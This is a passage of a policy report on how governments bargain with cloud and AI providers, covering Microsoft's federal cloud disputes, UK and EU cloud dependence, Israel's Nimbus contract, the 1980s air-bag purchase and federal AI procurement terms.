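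The board concluded in March 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Other large providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. In September 2023, Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably stole the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but left the mistake in place for six months and corrected it only after the board had asked repeatedly.

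The board also found that federal security rules did not consistently require good management of signing keys, so FedRAMP could have applied its rules to GCC correctly and still missed the weakness. The board recommended regular re-examination of widely used services, special reviews in serious cases and free logs for customers. FedRAMP approved GCC High nine months later.

### The engineers in China

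For nearly a decade Microsoft also used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department let only US citizens with security clearances see its most sensitive data. To satisfy officials worried about its foreign staff, Microsoft assigned Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", to supervise the engineers' work. ProPublica, which revealed the practice in July 2025, reported that many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, and that the arrangement had been critical to Microsoft's winning federal cloud business.

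On 18 July, a few days after the story appeared, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Pentagon to investigate, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should never have access to Pentagon systems. Microsoft announced the same day that it had stopped using China-based teams for this work. When ProPublica found that such teams also supported parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, Microsoft said it would take similar steps there. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its staff met the government's citizenship and location rules.

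In August the Department of Defense sent Microsoft a formal letter about a "breach of trust" and demanded an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers. In September the department banned technology contractors from using staff in China on its systems, and Congress later put the ban into law, as ProPublica reported.

The Pentagon quickly got what it wanted once it knew what to ask for. John Sherman, a former chief information officer there, said he had not known about the escorts and called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Justice Department officials were similarly uninformed and learned from the press that engineers in China had serviced GCC High, despite the department's citizenship rule. Microsoft admits that the written security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though it says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

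### Why some demands succeeded

The agencies depended on Microsoft just as much when it made these concessions as when it withheld the diagrams, and they won the concessions without a credible threat to leave. Hegseth and CISA asked for simple changes that any customer could understand, and competitors already avoided using engineers in China. Microsoft could make both changes without rebuilding old software.

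Publicity also mattered because Microsoft has more than a billion customers, and news of a security failure can worry all of them. The company therefore had far more at stake than the income from one agency. FedRAMP's doubts about GCC High stayed largely inside the government until 2026. By the time the public learned about them, the product had its approval, and Lorimer responded by defending it.

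With only three disputes, all involving one company, it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of cost. DeRusha's support for Conrad shows that high-level backing was not enough on its own. His support encouraged Conrad to end the review, but the demand for diagrams was still private and expensive to meet, and an important customer opposed Conrad.

### A smaller review office

The Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, reduced FedRAMP's staff and budget in 2025. By early 2026 the programme had about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, its lowest budget in a decade, yet it was approving record numbers of products. White House guidance from 2024 had called for an expert office that could test providers' security claims. GSA now says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves.

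GSA hopes that automation will make up for some of the lost staff. Under a reform called FedRAMP 20x, providers' systems will continuously produce security data that computers can check. GSA (2025) quoted Waterman as saying the early results prove "security and speed can coexist". Automated checks could reveal a late security update sooner than an annual audit, but they are less likely to reveal something nobody thought to measure, such as where a provider's engineers live.

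Many agencies are poorly prepared to make this judgement themselves. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three. The State Department, whose staff had caught the 2023 intrusion, could not show that it had reviewed the security reports from one of its providers. GAO also found in 2024 that 17 of 24 large agencies had no guidance requiring a plan for when a provider breaks its service terms.

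FedRAMP has become firmer in some ways. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) announced that ten services would lose their certification if their providers kept ignoring its emails. Providers of the other 652 had replied, but answering an email takes little effort. New rules on finding and fixing security weaknesses will be a better test. They become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them after 7 March 2027.

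These rules cover the same kind of problem that reviewers found in GCC High. If Microsoft missed the deadline, FedRAMP would face much the same choice as it did in 2024, possibly with more at stake. Microsoft is still adding products to its government cloud, including one for data analysis called Fabric (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*).

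### Reviewing an AI model

An AI model that an agency rents also runs on servers, so the agency needs to know where its data goes, who maintains the machines and what the logs record. A provider can document all of this much as it would for email. The agency would benefit from specifying the documents' format in the contract and getting them before its staff rely on the service. The government could also choose the assessor and have the provider pay, so that the assessor would not depend on the provider for future work.

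The model itself is harder to document. An engineer with enough time could trace an email's path through Microsoft's old code, but a model's answers come from billions of learned numbers, and even its developer cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Reviewers have to rely mainly on tests of the model's behavior, which have few settled standards. A developer that made Bergin's complaint would therefore have a better case than Microsoft did. Developers also update their models often, so an approval may soon apply to a version that nobody uses.

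AI can make ordinary software easier to inspect. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model helped Microsoft find 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, its collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. With a tool like that, a small review office could examine far more code than FedRAMP's staff did in 480 hours. The office would still need the provider's permission to see the code, and someone would have to fix the bugs it found. Microsoft's engineers were struggling to fix the SharePoint bugs as fast as the model found them.

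Refusing to approve an AI model should be easier than refusing GCC High, because agencies can usually find a similar model elsewhere. That advantage could disappear if the model comes as part of an office suite, since an agency might then have to replace its email and document software to replace the model.

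## Renting from foreign companies: Britain and Israel

The US government is one of Microsoft's customers, and it also makes the laws that apply where the company is headquartered. Most other governments that rent from Microsoft, Amazon or Google have less power over them, because all three companies answer first to the US government.

A British regulator can fine Amazon's British business and set conditions on what it sells in Britain, but it cannot easily make engineers in Seattle explain or redesign a system. The most it can threaten is the loss of Amazon's earnings in Britain, and even a large country's public sector is a small part of a global company's sales. Amazon must also obey American orders. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that a US-owned provider holds on British soil, as The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026)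 notes.

### How much Britain rents

In 2023/24, 95 per cent of British public bodies bought cloud services from hyperscalers, according to The Next Web. The figure rises to 99 per cent of more than 1,100 bodies if it includes software that runs on those clouds. Public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers that year, including £9.9 billion with hyperscalers or firms that resell their services.

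The hyperscalers earned less than £9.9 billion, because that total includes what resellers such as Capgemini and Accenture charge for their own work. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was one of the largest spenders at £1.01 billion, but it paid Amazon only £93 million directly the following year.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, used a much narrower measure. *Appendix K* of its 2025 report on the cloud market found that public bodies bought £363 million of cloud hosting in 2022/23 through G-Cloud, the government's main catalogue of approved services. The CMA thought the public sector might account for at least 5 per cent of a British market worth about £7 billion a year.

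By a rough estimate, the government could threaten more of Amazon's revenue as a lawmaker than as a customer. Amazon received 56 per cent of the G-Cloud hosting money, or about £200 million. If it has 40 per cent of the whole market, the top of the CMA's range, its British cloud sales are about £2.8 billion. A law that put all those sales at risk would threaten about 14 times as much revenue as the loss of the G-Cloud orders. The true ratio is probably lower, since some public money reaches Amazon by other routes.

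### The Cabinet Office paper

In spring 2024 The Register, a technology news site, disclosed a Cabinet Office paper by Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a consultant to the department's digital office. The Cabinet Office sets purchasing policy for British ministries. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nesbitt-Smith wrote that concentration and lock-in "inhibit UK government's negotiating power over the cloud vendors", and that within a decade the public sector might be unable to negotiate good terms. He estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received about 45 per cent of the government's cloud spending.

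Nesbitt-Smith was also urging the government to set up a shared cloud marketplace, and his most serious claims were predictions. Amazon replied that departments saved up to 60 per cent by using its cloud and would stay only as long as it gave them good value. The government pointed out that G-Cloud listed 5,000 suppliers, most of them small or medium-sized.

Some evidence counts against the paper. The government's purchasing agency has agreements with six providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that set minimum terms for every public body. One public customer told the CMA that the newest of these agreements were mostly better than the earlier ones, so lock-in had evidently not yet stopped the government from improving its terms.

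But none of the public customers that the CMA spoke to had ever switched provider. The government was also poorly prepared to bargain, and would have bargained badly even if it could switch easily. The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found that 15 people managed the government's relationships with its 19 largest digital suppliers. They knew too little about departments' planned purchases to use the government's full buying power. The auditors also found no shared strategy for dealing with the few companies that dominate the market.

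### One bidder for the tax authority

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, lost most of its alternatives before it signed a contract. It wanted to move its servers out of three Fujitsu data centres and restricted the tender to hyperscalers. In June 2025 it approached Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, but said it didn't have time to test the market fully. It sent each company an information pack and spoke with each for two hours.

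Amazon won HMRC's ten-year, £473 million contract as the only bidder left, according to Computer Weekly's *Flaws in government procurement show in HMRC £473m AWS award*. Oracle and Microsoft had dropped out, followed by IBM and Google. HMRC says it followed the rules and got value for money.

The article does not explain why the other four withdrew. If they thought the work would be unprofitable, HMRC's requirements may have reduced competition more than Amazon's market power did. HMRC could still have refused Amazon's offer, but it would have had to stay longer in data centres it had decided to leave. Bill McLuggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, expects HMRC to be in a worse bargaining position after the move. He said that "virtually all your leverage disappears" once a department has rebuilt its old systems for Amazon's cloud.

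### The competition regulator's choice

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025 and concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Both charged egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and technical differences between clouds made it hard to use two together. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged customers of its own cloud, which made that software more expensive to run on their clouds. In its provisional findings, the CMA had estimated that more effective competition could save customers over £400 million a year, according to the law firm Travers Smith.

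The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary commitments instead. Under the main commitments, described in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies would drop egress fees for customers who were leaving, charge less for moving data between clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

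The CMA wanted quick results and kept the option of using its formal powers later. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision sensible and pragmatic in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, objected that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

The CMA checked progress in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reported that both companies had dropped the switching fees and linked their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA still wanted the two companies to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move whole systems from one cloud to another. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

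The CMA opened a separate investigation in May 2026 because Microsoft had made no material progress on the software prices. In October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open to rivals. The CMA wants to examine early on whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

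Amazon and Microsoft made their concessions while the CMA was deciding whether to designate them, so the threat of regulation probably influenced them more than the government's business did. Britain also benefited from its larger neighbour, the European Union. The companies agreed to extend to British customers some technical standards they expected to adopt there, which presumably cost them less than developing something for Britain alone. The EU may go further than Britain. Hale (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, that the EU might name both companies "gatekeepers", a status that carries binding obligations.

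### Did Britain lose any safety terms?

Nearly all the British evidence concerns prices and choice. The CMA treated national resilience as outside its investigation, and neither the auditors nor the Cabinet Office paper gives a clear example of a provider refusing a security requirement.

The government seems to have given up some protections without providers needing to use any bargaining power. Owen Sayers, a consultant who has worked on public technology projects for decades, told Computer Weekly that departments sometimes believe their contracts keep data in Britain when the standard terms they have accepted allow the provider to move it abroad. The National Audit Office found that purchasing teams sometimes save money by removing requirements that specialists consider essential, including ones for reliability and security.

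Britain has also gained protections it did not negotiate. For example, American officials sought free logs from Microsoft, and customers worldwide received them after the 2023 break-in. But Britain can count on such protections only when a larger customer wants them too.

Avoiding lock-in can reduce security. The British government guidance *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud* says that technical lock-in is impossible to avoid completely and that the benefits often outweigh the risks. It notes that services specific to one provider can simplify security updates and prevent common attacks. A department that used only the most basic services, so that it could leave its provider at any time, would have to do more of this work itself. The guidance advises departments to estimate the cost and time of leaving in each business case, and says that some organisations check their estimates by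 rebuilding important parts of a system on another cloud.

### The European Union's sovereignty package

US companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a "tech sovereignty" package to reduce this dependence (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*). The most important part for government purchasing, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud services into four levels according to who controls them, where they keep data, how they obtain their equipment and how secure they are.

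All public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Functions such as defence, policing and border control would need higher levels, with independent audits. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, considers which levels American companies could reach.

| Level | What it involves | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minimum for every public body | Yes |
| 2 | More separation between European data and the United States | Possibly, through a cloud in which a European partner owns the majority |
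| 3 | Stricter limits on foreign control | Only if the Commission grants an exception |
| 4 | Full European control, for about 1 per cent of public services | No |

The Commission estimates a cost of €16.6 million to €18.6 million for a large administration such as a ministry, or about €3.5 million a year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. It found the cost of moving existing systems harder to estimate, but a threat to leave a provider depends on that cost. It expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, much of it by buying jointly. The package also mentions €200 billion for data centres and €100 billion for cloud and AI, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) says these sums are mostly targets for attracting investment.

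Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Blancato notes that it contains no general requirement to buy European, which the Commission left out to avoid American retaliation. It also leaves enforcement to member states, so hyperscalers could look for contracts in the more lenient ones. CISPE, a trade group for European cloud companies, sees loopholes for American providers, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. Buyers could also claim an exception if the cost of complying were disproportionate, and the law firm Eubelius observes that the proposal does not define "disproportionate".

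Another law firm, CMS, makes the opposite complaint. Its *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* calls ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" tools for judging risk in an industry with suppliers all over the world. This is a fair point about safety in particular. European ownership protects a ministry against an American order, but it does not make the provider fix security weaknesses any faster. The independent audits would do more to speed up those fixes, if the auditors got better access than Microsoft's auditors did in the United States.

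The Act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Nine days after the Commission published it, a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended, giving the Act's supporters an example of the dependence they had described, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Britain and the EU worry mostly about high prices and what a foreign government might do to them, while Israel has had to deal with a foreign provider that objected to its conduct.

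In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza. The Israeli military responded that it was not working with Microsoft to store or process data.

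Microsoft had reviewed its work for Israel a few months earlier and said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It now hired an American law firm to review the work again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the reports. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Microsoft continued to sell other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

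Microsoft could easily afford to lose this business, and its own employees had been protesting. Finding out how the customer was using its product was much harder. Because Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' data, its reviewers relied on the company's own business records. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain. Without a leak, the company might never have enforced its rule.

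Microsoft's use restriction may have changed which company stored the recordings without ending the surveillance, because Unit 8200 could move its data quickly. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said losing Microsoft's services would not damage the military's operations.

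### The Nimbus contract

Israel had already tried to prevent this kind of dispute with its other main cloud suppliers. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to ministries, the military and other public bodies. The same three news organisations reported on the contract's terms in October 2025, using leaked Israeli finance ministry documents.

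In an ordinary cloud contract, the provider writes the acceptable-use rules, decides whether a customer has broken them, and can suspend service if so. The Nimbus contract reportedly allows Israeli public bodies to use the services for almost anything that Israeli law permits. Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict a public body's access, even if that body breaks their usual rules. A company that did so could face financial penalties and a lawsuit.

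This wording gives the Israeli government the decision that Microsoft had kept for itself. Microsoft could treat the mass surveillance as a breach of its terms and switch off the services involved. If Google had found the same recordings on its own cloud, it would still have been technically able to switch off the same services, but doing so would have breached its contract.

Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to leave. They were open about the general aim. In 2021, a finance ministry lawyer said that the tender would not allow the companies to shut down services in response to a boycott.

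The parties describe the contract differently. Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks. The finance ministry says that strict obligations bind both companies and protect Israel's vital interests, but it will not publish them. Both statements could be true if the contract adopts Google's policy but limits what Google can do about a violation. Outsiders cannot check this without the full text.

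The leaked documents also describe a way for the companies to alert Israel to secret foreign court orders. If a foreign court made one of them hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would identify the country by making a small payment to the Israeli government. The amount would be based on the country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is +1. Google and Amazon both deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denies that it makes companies break the law.

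Israel is a much smaller customer than Britain, but it got these terms by asking for them while several companies were competing for the contract, as the US Army did when it wanted technical data for the Stryker's gun system. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus and lost, partly because it would not accept some of Israel's demands, according to people familiar with the talks. A promise not to withdraw also costs a provider nothing until a dispute arises, whereas a security condition may require expensive work from the first day.

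The terms remove a check on how Israel uses the technology, which matters most to Palestinians, who have no say in the contract. The terms also do not bind the US government. If it ordered Google and Amazon to stop serving an Israeli agency, the companies would almost certainly obey and deal with the contract penalties afterwards.

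## The US government as a large customer: air bags, then AI models

The US government is a far larger customer than Israel or Britain, and its orders can change what companies sell to everyone else. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader has often cited the air bag as proof. In the mid-1980s GSA, the federal purchasing agency, ordered about 5,000 Fords with air bags when no American carmaker offered them to the public. By the end of the decade the industry was preparing to put them in millions of cars, though an upcoming federal safety rule was probably a bigger reason than the order.

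### An order for 5,000 Fords

An air bag inflates in a crash whether or not the driver is wearing a seat belt, which mattered in the early 1980s, when only about one American in eight wore one. A 1977 federal rule would have required carmakers to install either air bags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled the rule. He expected carmakers to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that drivers could unhook and ignore.

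Albaum (2005) writes in *Safety Sells*, a history of air-bag regulation, that the cancellation could have put the companies that made air bags out of business. Albaum had worked for an insurer that campaigned for air bags, and the book had support from an insurers' research institute that also promoted them.

Peck still wanted air bags on the road, so he asked the big American carmakers to offer them voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler showed no interest. But Ford was still paying for an idle pilot plant, and one of its safety engineers worked out a plan with Peck for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver-side air bags. When GSA and Peck's agency announced this in April 1983, they did not mention that Ford was already waiting to supply the cars.

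Nader says the idea began with him, at a 1982 meeting where he persuaded GSA's head, Gerald Carmen, to buy the cars. Albaum describes a smaller role, saying Nader helped with the negotiations and with finding private companies to buy some of the cars. Both say Ford was the company willing to supply the cars, and Nader adds that it was the only bidder. General Motors opposed the order, as Nader reported at the time in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*.

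NHTSA paid for the air bags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for the order. Albaum says NHTSA paid $7,000 a car, but that is probably the price of the whole vehicle. GSA bought another 1,500 cars with air bags in 1987 for $12 million, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

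NHTSA covered the whole extra cost of the air bags, so it did not have to threaten Ford. A buyer can do this even when it has little leverage. But the order was too small to persuade a company that did not want it, and General Motors stayed out.

### What followed in the market

Ford delivered the first cars in February 1985. At the ceremony, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said the government was showing how to "use its purchasing power to promote advances in safety" (Dole, 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). She also said she hoped manufacturers would now offer air bags to anyone who wanted them.

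Ford offered air bags as an $830 option on two 1986 models, but hardly anyone bought them. The insurers' institute had expected about 5 per cent of 350,000 buyers, or 17,500 people, to choose the option. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749 cars with air bags, and a sales push brought the total to only 1,453 by May, less than a third of the government's first order. Ford then temporarily cut the option's price to $295.

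Mercedes-Benz put far more cars with air bags on the road without a federal order, though Peck had lobbied it too. It made driver-side air bags standard on all its American models by 1986. In early 1988 Nader counted nearly 300,000 vehicles with driver-side air bags on American roads, most of them Mercedes. The federal government had bought about 6,800 Fords with air bags by then, equal to roughly 2 per cent of Nader's total.

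Meanwhile, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Peck had cancelled the safety rule unlawfully, and Dole issued a new version in July 1984, three months after Ford agreed to supply the government's cars. Carmakers had to put automatic protection in 10 per cent of their cars built after September 1986, and the required share rose in steps to all cars built after September 1989. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat-belt laws, but too few did. A car with air bags could count as one and a half cars towards the quota.

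Ford then asked NHTSA to count a car with only a driver-side air bag as complying, because it had not solved the problems of passenger-side bags, which could hurt children. In return it offered to build such cars in very large numbers. NHTSA agreed in March 1987 and let the concession run until September 1993. In May 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver-side air bags standard, starting with six car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). Late that year a survey by the insurers' institute found that carmakers planned to build 480,000 cars with driver-side bags for the 1989 model year and 3.3 million for the 1990 model year, the first in which the rule covered every new car.

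An American Prospect article co-written by Nader later credited GSA's order with prompting Ford to sell air bags and starting a race that other companies joined. Albaum considers Dole's rule the most influential decision in the history of air bags, and the dates and sales figures support him. Few drivers would pay for an air bag in 1986, but every carmaker had to plan for the rule's 1989 deadline.

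The order did help. The rule also allowed automatic belts, and without the order Ford might have closed its air-bag programme and carmakers might have had little choice except belts. The order also provided experience of air bags in ordinary driving. GAO had warned that the fleet was too small to prove statistically that air bags prevented injuries, but expected it to show whether they were reliable and whether drivers accepted them. By March 1989 air bags had inflated in 167 crashes involving the government's Fords and a group of police cars retrofitted with air bags. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles* (Roberts, 1989) reports that most of the drivers had minor injuries or none, and that no driver's injuries were worse than serious but survivable. In one other crash, a head-on collision with a truck at about 95 miles an hour, the bag did not inflate and the driver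 died, though NHTSA judged that nobody could have survived the collision.

### Green buildings in California

One order placed while a rule was pending cannot show the effect of purchasing alone. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, could come closer to isolating that effect because they could compare California cities that had adopted a purchasing rule with many similar cities that had not.

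The rules required new city-owned buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED. LEED is a certificate from a non-profit group, which gives points for features as cheap as bicycle racks or as expensive as cleaning up polluted land. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel studied whether these developers still registered more buildings for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

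The study compared 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 that had not. It matched the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. The matched groups also turned out to be similar in income, education and number of solar installations. The comparison left out the four largest cities, which had no good match, and any city whose rule also applied to private builders.

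Simcoe and Toffel then did the same for 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. A city that favours green buildings might also give their developers faster permits, which could be the real cause of any increase there, but it could not speed up permits in a neighbouring city.

| Increase for each year a rule was in force | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
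| Architects, engineers and others with LEED accreditation | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each percentage is the yearly increase as a share of the average city's total by 2008, which was 7.4 private buildings in the first group and 1.3 among the neighbours.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules got developers and architects to stop waiting for each other. Developers did not want to build to the standard until local architects and contractors knew how, and the architects did not want to train until they could see some demand. The city's own buildings provided that demand. If the rules had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, and they did not.

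The results are less firm than they appear in the table. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities from year to year, the increase in cities with a rule was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in neighbouring cities was significant. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the rules took effect. They may have heard the public debate, or those regions may have been changing anyway.

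Simcoe and Toffel also warn against applying the result where government is a small part of the market, where buyers gain little directly, or where the technology is mature. Government paid for about a quarter of American maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings rented for 3 to 5 per cent more. The federal government provides a much smaller share of a leading AI developer's revenue, and a developer may not be able to charge more for a safer model. But standards for testing AI are as unsettled as those for green building were in 2001, so a large buyer could help establish them.

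### Chatbots for a dollar

Forty years after Carmen's order, GSA began using its position as a central buyer to get AI models cheaply. Under a programme called OneGov, it negotiates one agreement with a technology company for all federal agencies. In August 2025 it arranged for each agency to have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (Government Executive, 2025). The same month it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025) and that Google's Gemini would cost 47 cents per agency (GSA, 2025).

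There is no public sign that the government promised the companies anything beyond these token payments, but the deals did give them access to many potential users. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI agreements by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

GSA (2026) says the AI agreements have saved the government $1.4 billion. The figure presumably compares the agreements' nominal prices with normal ones. Agencies might have bought far fewer licences at normal prices, so the real saving may be smaller.

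Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, warned in March 2026 that the real costs would come later. She worried that habit, rather than any technical barrier, would tie agencies to one product, because staff with months of projects in one chatbot would not want to start again in another. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, urging them to secure good terms while the tools were still almost free.

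Prices rose when the first agreements ended in September 2026, but not to the full commercial rate. OpenAI now charges by use, at half its normal price, until the end of 2028. It also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic gives a 40 per cent discount until January 2029. Google extended its 47-cent price to February 2027, while xAI charges 42 cents and Perplexity 25 cents until March. These terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in late November (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI).

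The government kept some bargaining power over price, because an agency that dislikes OpenAI's new rates can still try three rival products for less than a dollar each. But a percentage discount may not protect an agency from higher costs if the normal price rises, and an agency whose staff use ChatGPT all day will pay far more than it did in 2025.

### What a dollar buys

If a provider breaks a safety term, an agency that pays only a dollar for the service cannot punish the provider by withholding payment or asking for a refund, because the sum is too small to matter. The provider loses money on every question that agency staff type, so in the short run it would be better off without the account.

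Any leverage the agency has comes from what the developer expects to gain later. Suppose a developer spends $1 million serving an agency in the introductory year and hopes to make a $3 million profit from it afterwards. The account is worth $2 million to the developer, so it would accept a safety condition costing up to that amount rather than lose the account. A developer that expected no later sales or benefit to its reputation would refuse any condition that cost money.

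At the end of the year the developer has already spent the $1 million, so it stands to lose the full $3 million. In principle the agency could therefore ask for more at renewal than at the start, but by then its staff depend on the product, and the developer can tell how much from a year of records. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to base their new prices on usage during the introductory period. That may make the prices fairer, but vendors can also use the same data to see which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

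OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms and conditions as part of the 2026 agreement, and GSA says these help protect government data. A developer would probably accept such terms from a customer of almost any size, since many companies ask for the same protection. GSA has not shown that its cheap agreements include any condition that a developer would have found burdensome.

### Federal rules for buying AI

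In April 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies general rules for buying AI in a memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The rules cover contracts that agencies have put out to bid since October 2025, but not AI in national security systems. That exception could be large, because the Defense Department holds nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts.

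In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under guidance issued that December, agencies had to write this requirement into contracts and ask vendors for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

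GSA went further in March 2026 with a draft clause for civilian contracts. The first version would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. GSA published it about a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over similar wording, and later revised it.

| Subject | What the rules or drafts ask for | Is it a safety condition? |
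|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Data and models that an agency can move elsewhere, and clear prices | Not directly, but it makes a threat to leave more believable |
| Data | No training of commercial AI on non-public government data without consent | Yes |
| Testing | The ability to test and monitor the system, and notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Yes |
| Model behaviour | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | Partly |
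| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | No, it removes limits set by the provider |

Accurate answers can prevent harm, such as when an official uses a model to check someone's medical benefits. Neutrality is harder to classify. A government may reasonably want tools that do not favour one party, but officials and vendors have not agreed on how to measure this, and an administration could invoke neutrality to punish vendors for answers it dislikes.

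Like Israel's Nimbus contract, the clause on permitted use would take the decision about acceptable use away from the provider. Its supporters can argue that elected officials and courts, not companies, should decide what the government may do. The clause would still remove one check on harmful but legal uses, and nothing else in the table would replace that check.

An agency can verify some of these terms much more easily than others. It can check portability by exporting its records and loading them into a rival's product, but it cannot see whether a developer has trained on its data, so there it has to rely on audits or the developer's fear of exposure. FedRAMP's security review covers some of this, but agencies can start using a service before the review ends, as they did with Microsoft's government cloud.

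### Cities with little leverage

Local governments buy many of the same products with much less money. Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. A lot of the cities' AI never went through competitive bidding, because some tools were free or cost too little to require it, and others arrived as new features in software the city already had. In those cases nobody had an obvious occasion to ask for safety terms.

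Even when employees asked, they had trouble getting vendors to explain how a product worked or how well it performed. A city that wants a test result has little to offer a national vendor in exchange, and it may have nobody who can interpret it.

Cities can reduce this problem by asking vendors for the same things. A coalition of local governments led by San José has written a standard fact sheet and contract terms for AI vendors, so a company can prepare one set of answers for many customers. OneGov uses the same principle at the federal level. GSA's new OpenAI agreement is also open to state, local and tribal governments, so a small city could benefit from terms it would struggle to negotiate itself.

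### Which safety features spread

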